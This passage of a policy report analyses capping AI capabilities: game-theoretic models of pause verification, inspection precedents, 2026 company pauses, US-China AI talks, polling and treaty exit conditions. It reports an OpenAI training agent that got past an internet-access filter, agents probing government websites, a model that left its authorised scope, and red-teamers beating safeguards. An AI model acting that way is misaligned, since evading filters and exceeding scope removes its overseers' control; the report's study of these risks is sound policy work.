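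They also attribute 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute to one design change, the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer. A secret project could therefore make little progress for years and then catch up suddenly. Negotiators who based a limit on the average rate of progress might get no warning of the jump.

A research ban should slow this down. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 15 months would become nearly 13 years. Progress might slow much less than that, because the remaining researchers could choose the most promising work or use AI to do it. Without a research ban, a limit on compute might hold back a well-equipped cheat for only a year or two.

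### How long would both sides keep paying for inspections?

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long two countries would find a pause worth the cost of monitoring it. In its main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. That learning slows as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

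When both countries pause, the leader has those 12 months to discover a breakout and restart its own programme. Any delay in restarting shortens this response window. The window also shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster.

Gan then treats the pause as a prisoner's dilemma. For each country, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2, and a race 1.0. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both end up in the race. When the chance of timely discovery is p, a cheat can expect

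p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This falls below 2.5 once p passes 32%. Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat, but a country that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would still succeed about two-thirds of the time. A government that feared even one successful cheat would want much stricter checks.

Inspectors have to look more often when the window is shorter. Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race.

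| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections, although the gap between them hasn't changed.

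The agreement lasts longer if the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify that it does, because the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes that this cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, and cooperation can then last until month 25.5. Safety progress can support a ceiling in this way, provided that cheating ends the arrangement and its benefits.

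| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Two months' delay before the other side can restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never begins |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

The calculation stops at 31.8 months because by then a cheat would not have time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. The figure does not mean that cooperation fails at that point.

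All these dates depend on assumed inputs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The results are also sensitive to the assumed level of risk. The game uses a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the paper's simulation of a race gives 80%. With the simulated risks, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the follower. If the technology is assumed to be much safer, cooperation lasts only 0.1 months at the original monitoring cost, because a pause brings less benefit.

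The window shrinks because chip stocks keep growing. If they stopped growing, a secret programme that started late in the pause would have no more compute than one that started early. There is therefore a strong reason for an agreement meant to last five years, like Plan A's pause, to limit chip production as well as training. Such a limit would not prevent secret improvements in algorithms.

### What if only one country has rules?

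Rules that make one country's AI safer can make the world less safe if its rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two domestic rules for the leading country. The first slows development whenever the monthly risk would exceed a fixed level, and the second makes developers use older AI models for their own research. When the calculation covers only the leader's projects, the first rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the second lowers it to 68%. When the calculation includes the rival, the first rule raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, and the second raises it to 87%.

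Both rules cause this problem because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety research. An earlier restraint works better. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety, the global risk falls to 29%, although the follower has caught up by the end of the pause.

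The increase in risk depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its programme. If the rival's programme can still cause a catastrophe afterwards, the chance of one is 99% in a race and between 97% and 99% under the two rules, so the rules no longer make matters worse but hardly help. The early pause also reduces the risk by much less, leaving a 94% chance of catastrophe. A country can't remove the danger from a rival's project by regulating its own companies, so even with well-timed domestic rules it still has a reason to seek an agreement.

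### The hidden weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections, shows the danger of an agreement that nobody can check. The Soviet Union helped create it but then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

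Fourteen years passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. If inspectors found cheating at an average rate of once in 14 years, they would have about a 7% chance of finding it within 12 months, compared with the 32% needed in Gan's example. One case can't establish a reliable rate, and a treaty with inspectors should do better than one without them. Large data centres are easier to see than a laboratory. But a small AI research project could look even more innocent than the Soviet one, since it would need no dangerous germs and might share its building and staff with permitted work.

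The case supports Scher's decision to put whistleblowers first, because an insider revealed what satellites and a deadly accident had not proved. It also shows that governments may have to wait a long time for a whistleblower.

### Why countries refuse inspections

Inspections would have made the Soviet programme harder to hide, but they can also make the inspected country less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why countries so seldom limit their weapons, because a country can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. But an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal can work only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting country too much of a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

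Their model may explain why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had no forbidden weapons programme left to hide. Its government believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow it. The refusals made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses. But countries agreed to limit their largest warships, because spies could count them without permission.

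Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent, but it is encouraging for only part of their plan. A rival can see very large data centres from outside, as it could see battleships. A ban on research is harder to check, because foreign inspectors might need access to code, staff and secret military projects. They could also learn where a data centre gets its power, which would be useful to a government planning sabotage.

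Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not this loss of security. In the main example, doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent any agreement. If a government valued its secrets as much as the money it paid for inspections, its cost would effectively double. The two sides would then not agree to a pause, even though inspections would have worked.

Better technology could reduce the problem. Scher's automated code review would reveal less than a human reader, and MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites use more instruments and admit fewer foreign visitors. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive nuclear inspections in the START treaties despite their deep distrust. Coe and Vaynman agree that such deals are possible when the danger from inspections is fairly mild, but they find that this was rare. Nobody has tested these methods on a rival's secret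 data centre, so it is too early to say whether AI will be an exception.

### Are governments running out of time?

Governments may find restraint much harder if they wait until they are sure they need it. Barnett describes 15 developments that could take away the option of restraint. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

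Restraint would be harder to check once a dangerous model existed. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. The weights of a leading open model (the numbers that training produces) take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government could promise to delete a dangerous model but couldn't prove that no copy remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used even small clusters.

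Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any model that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, so the deadline is earlier than it may sound. Models already do some alignment research, and similar skills can speed up capability research. Nobody knows exactly when that help becomes substantial, so a government might pass the deadline without noticing.

He recommends five kinds of preparation:

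- Find existing stocks of AI chips, act against smuggling and require secure location tracking in new chips. Small customers should rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production concentrated in a few places that inspectors could monitor.
- Pay for research into ways of telling training from ordinary use, and make them robust against attacks by states.
- Require developers to report their models' abilities, their chip stocks and serious incidents, and protect employees who expose problems.
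- Begin talks between the United States and China, starting with the exchange of information about data centres and progress in AI.

None of these measures would stop AI development. Barnett's case for them is strongest where the effects of delay can't be undone, as with the sale of untracked chips. It is weaker where the measures could provoke the developments he fears, since export controls meant to keep production concentrated may encourage China to build more of its own chip industry, as critics of American policy already argue. And because he says there is no clear point of no return, his argument doesn't show how much a government should give up to act this year instead of next.

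Exchanging information about data centres looks like the easiest place to start. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so each country could confirm the locations of its own without giving away much, and compare the other's list with what its intelligence agencies had found.

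## What have companies and the two governments done so far?

The American and Chinese governments began a new round of talks about AI in September 2026. By then some companies had paused parts of their work, although no law or treaty required them to. These pauses test how far a company will hold back while its rivals are free to continue.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

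A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone doesn't stop its rivals. But if every company followed the new rule, at most one would have to pause. Suppose three companies score 100, 98 and 97 on capability, and each considers a ten-point lead significant. None of them would have to stop, however dangerous their systems were. All three would have stopped if they had all made and kept the old pledge. Amodei's later proviso, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, applies the same principle to countries.

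Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, so the newsletter Transformer's headline about the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was premature.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's pauses came after the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It stopped any internal work with the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path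 to Astra* (2026). The company started to release Astra six days after that run began.

Anthropic slowed some of its work in the same month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The next day it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1.

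The broadest pause came in September. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no restart date but said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

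A few days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than they would have for the shelved model. The release dates aren't enough to work out how long training stopped, because some of the work on GPT-6.2 may have come before the pause.

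| What the company limited | For how long | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release-focused reinforcement learning (August) | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training of its own |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks for the training | OpenAI paused some training, then released Astra on 3 September |
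| OpenAI: other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | No end date given | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Successor released by 19 November | As above |

It is hard to tell from this whether rivals slowed down too. Release dates are weak evidence, because a model released in September did most of its training earlier. The two companies' pauses overlapped in August, but neither was part of an agreement between them. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, which limits who can use a model but not how fast the company develops the next one.

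The pauses were also too short to change the balance between capability and safety much. In the invented example with a ten-point gap, the safety range grows by five points a year, so a two-week halt would close the gap by about 0.2 points. But OpenAI was repairing particular faults, and a few weeks can be enough for that, especially when a company only has to extend safeguards it already uses in its products. Pauses of this length make sense as a response to accidents, but they would not give researchers time to solve a problem they didn't yet understand.

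### Calls to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, the petition that employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asked for government action but did not itself impose any limits. Companies that tried to agree on a shared pace of AI development without the government might conflict with American competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

On 12 September, Amodei went further than most of his rivals in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI improving itself was "starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

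Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes at the frontier, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

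OpenAI has since begun to let some evaluators in, so Amodei's essay did change a competitor's behavior. But OpenAI copied the step that slows a company down the least. An evaluator inside a company can report that it is going too fast, and could one day check that it is keeping to an agreed pace. Without an agreed pace, the company can hear the report and continue at the same speed.

### The American government

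American policy's first aim is to win the race. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and proposes to achieve this by removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. It also recommends research into how AI models work, how to control them and how to test them for dangers. The plan therefore supports doing safety research while the country continues to race.

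President Trump has often rejected limits since then. In mid-September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for all AI, including today's. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

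The next day Trump seemed to change his mind. He told reporters in Washington that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. He was under some pressure at home. A series of technical outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres.

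At the same briefing, however, Trump promised to keep pushing for data centres and to penalise American companies that tried to build them abroad. He wanted China to get only "older chips" and said he would accept selling it none. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

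Some members of Congress want an enforced limit on AI capabilities. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three men who proposed deterrence by sabotage in 2025. Wang finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He asks AI researchers to depart from the "default path", but the demand for a ban is Ansari's.

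### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, bring in an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

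The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It does not limit capabilities, training compute or how fast the companies can develop AI. Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

An external audit could still be useful. The Hugging Face incident happened partly because OpenAI didn't use safeguards it already had, and an auditor with enough access might notice that kind of failure. Nvidia's signature also matters, because a limit on compute would need the cooperation of the company that designs most AI chips. But an auditor can only check a company against a standard, and a company that writes its own, as Anthropic did in February, can rewrite it when competition makes it hard to follow.

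### The Chinese government and its companies

China's leaders talk more readily than Trump about controlling AI. At the White House summit in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When they met again in November, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

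In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which also includes preventing loss of control among its principles. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to safety measures such as testing their models and setting up safety teams.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI went further in May 2024, when it joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Rivals in both countries have therefore made the same conditional promise to stop, but each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody outside the company can make it stop when it reaches them.

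China's plans for international governance don't include a limit on AI capabilities either. In July 2025 the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that combines cooperation on safety with more computing infrastructure and open-source development. A year later Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran reports that he has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

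This emphasis on access makes a freeze harder for China to accept than a common ceiling, because a freeze would preserve the inequality Xi complains about. Open-source development also increases the number of models that no treaty can control.

China also prefers a different forum from the one most treaty designs assume. MIRI's draft, for example, begins with an agreement between the United States and China. In September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between those two countries would be enough to govern AI globally. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A deal that gave two countries a veto over everyone else would fit badly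 with that position.

Meanwhile the Chinese government is trying to make the country's AI more capable. Officials at the industry ministry said in early December that they would focus on key technologies, including high-performance chips and fundamental algorithms, and encourage research into brain-inspired AI and models that simulate the world. They valued the core of the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion) across more than 6,600 companies, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. The research ban in MIRI's draft would restrict work on better chips and general algorithms.

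Much of China's effort goes into using AI rather than making it more powerful. The same officials said that more than 30% of the country's large industrial firms had adopted it. People who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence can point to this emphasis, since industrial uses such as inspecting products don't require superintelligence. But some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. In September 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba announced a three-stage path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself and surpassing people. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that his company's goal is AGI. Neither goal is official policy, but the government has not forbidden them, and its work on chips would help both companies.

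### Talks inside the trade talks

The new dialogue on AI began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese economic officials met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit and discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks. China's commerce ministry called it the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, outside that mechanism.

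Xi's state visit followed, and at the end of it the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

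Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to warn each other directly of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared test methods would let each government check the other's warnings for itself.

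A warning channel is a modest step, though MIRI's gradual route to a treaty includes something similar early on. Its usefulness would depend on details that neither government has made public. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

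In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents were responsible. A government can't warn its rival about something its own companies haven't noticed or reported, so the channel would work much better if both countries required their developers to report incidents quickly.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person taking part. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

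VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry says the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks what human involvement would mean in practice. An officer might approve a whole operation in advance or have to confirm every strike. The governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how each could check on the other. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how it would monitor compliance.

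The idea has a precedent in a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, which makes it more ambitious and harder to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone had settled beforehand which decisions belonged to people.

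A rule of this kind wouldn't slow AI development, and Bessent said so. In his view the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An administration that reasons this way can sign agreements about how people use AI and continue to race without seeing a contradiction.

### Did the November exchange take place?

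Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported that they had formally confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. By early December, neither side appears to have confirmed that the session took place or published anything from it. UDN also says the two sides had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December, but both governments' own texts give November.

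The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, so a generous reader might count that conversation. The publicly known results were an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of unspecified guardrails. Officials had separately been arranging the agenda and participants for the session on the 27th, which suggests that they didn't regard the summit as a substitute for it.

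The trade mechanism is a useful channel for the dialogue because Bessent and He meet often and have access to their presidents, and it has already produced agreements on tariffs. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the two sides to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones such as AI and chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

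A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting remote access to computing power abroad. It also objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports. The Treasury also leads the US side of the AI talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Before then, Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

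### What the public wants

A cap on AI capabilities would probably have public support, at least in the United States and Britain. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result.

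The 64% combines supporters of two different policies. Some want a limit that could be relaxed once AI is proven safe, while those who answered "never" want a permanent one. Both groups would support a limit today, but they would disagree about keeping it once researchers claimed to have proof of safety.

An earlier American poll asked a different question and had a similar result. In 2023, 63% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, while 16% disagreed and the rest were unsure, Vox reported. In Britain, a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% would require developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, TIME reported in February 2025. The difference suggests that many people prefer a safety test to a ban, although a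 test that no developer could pass would amount to a ban.

Going by the questions as reported, pollsters did not ask people what they would give up for a limit, or whether they would still want one if a rival country refused to join. Governments face both of these choices. The polls also cover only Americans, so a Chinese negotiator can see from them that American voters are uneasy, but an American negotiator can learn nothing from them about opinion in China.

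### Sorting the record

| Step | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Ceiling | Asks for an international framework to slow development, but binds nobody |
| Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly safety | The companies stopped some work for a few weeks and kept no lasting limit |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety | Kept an unreliable model from the public |
| Outside evaluators in companies | Safety | Improves checking, and could later help to verify a limit |
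| White House Accord | Safety | Requires controls and audits, but no limit on capability or speed |
| Chinese companies' commitments of 2024 | Safety | Promise testing and safety teams |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Safety | Would share test methods and warnings; an early step on some routes to a treaty |
| Understanding on military decisions | Neither | Limits how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes |
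| "Joint guardrails" | Unknown | Neither government has published any content |
| Removal of Anthropic's pause pledge | Neither | Took away a possible limit |
| American aim of dominance and Chinese work on chips and algorithms | Neither | Both raise capability |

Most of the entries marked "safety" would help developers apply existing methods, but few fund new research.

American chip controls are in a narrow sense the nearest thing to a ceiling on AI capabilities so far, because no other measure by either government forcibly lowers the capability a developer can reach. But the United States imposes them on China while American companies keep going, and Bessent defends the American lead that they protect. Like the controls, a shared ceiling would require knowing where chips are and who rents them, but it would have to apply in both countries.

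## When should a ceiling be lifted, and what does waiting cost?

Most people who want a ceiling would raise it once safety research had done enough, so someone has to decide what counts as enough. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, but MIRI has proposed conditions for ending it. Finke quotes three of them: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Two governments that distrust each other could argue for years about whether any of these had been met.

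Finke asks which conditions governments might accept for raising a cap on training compute. He assumes that NATO members and China have signed the cap but some weaker countries have not. The signatories raise it in steps, one each time they meet a condition. Nobody can switch off another country's chips, so a country that breaks the agreement mostly risks its reputation.

### How earlier treaties end

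The arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed offer little guidance on when to lift a ceiling, because none includes a condition for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a country can leave before then, and several countries have left. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty when the treaty's minimum term of about 14 years ran out. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice used the exit clause of the Paris Agreement on climate change.

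The ozone treaties are the most useful precedent. When countries signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, they didn't yet know what limits the ozone layer needed, so they mainly promised to do research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits, and no country has left either treaty. Finke would reverse the order for AI, which moves much faster than ozone loss. The limits would come first, and members would work out the conditions for lifting them while they were in force.

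### Grading the ways out

Finke grades each kind of condition by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

- Accuracy: the condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it or opponents of AI try to keep the limit forever.
- Sovereignty: a country can still leave if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
- Verifiability: all the members can tell whether the condition holds.
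- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

| Condition for lifting the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
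| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members specify the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Under international law, the members of a treaty with no exit could still end it by unanimous consent. They might also claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed, for example if an outsider were about to overtake them. (Finke's text rates the precedent for this option as low, although his table has "medium".)

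A fixed term is simple, but its end date isn't tied to the danger. Developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race. A cap on compute also loosens as algorithms improve, unless the members keep lowering it. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's authors assume, a training run at their ceiling could, after five years, match one that would have needed about 240 times as much compute at the start.

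"Preparedness" covers both expert consensus and solved technical problems, and it is the only option Finke rates highly for accuracy. The members could ask a council of experts whether lifting the limit would make human extinction much more likely over the next 25 years. But a government might be more or less cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment, and would then feel it had handed over an important decision.

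The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved particular problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. Finke sketches three possible tests, none of which he thinks would be enough by itself:

- Developers prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements. Many people in the field consider this intractable.
- Well-paid testers spend a fixed amount of time trying to make a capable system produce harmful output, and fail.
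- Researchers explain a capable system's outputs through a complete list of the concepts it uses internally.

The second test is the closest to practical use, but its results so far call for caution. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body that raised a ceiling after the first result would have acted too early. The test also measures resistance to misuse, which is a different problem from loss of control.

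Finke's remaining options have weaknesses. A few years without accidents under a ceiling would be weak evidence that the stronger systems it forbids are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could stage an accident. A global AI project would give its members more control over the balance between safety and speed. But it might become more powerful than any of them, and a country whose participation was essential could keep the ceiling in place by refusing to join.

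Finke recommends limits that would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The conditions would need the members' agreement. If members couldn't agree, they could extend the limits agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Members would therefore have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

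The agreement is weakest when its members disagree. Extending it requires their consent, so a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition for lifting the limits and then refuse the extension. If the limits instead continued by default, as they do in MIRI's draft, a country that never wanted to lift them could block every condition. Finke suggests that a designated group of members could decide for everyone. This would stop a minor member from blocking a decision, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on joining the group.

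### Approving a system without revealing how it works

Suppose the members have agreed on conditions and an American company says its next system meets them. Someone has to check the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Carlsmith thinks such a review could work well within one country. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise review a company's secrets without passing them to competitors.

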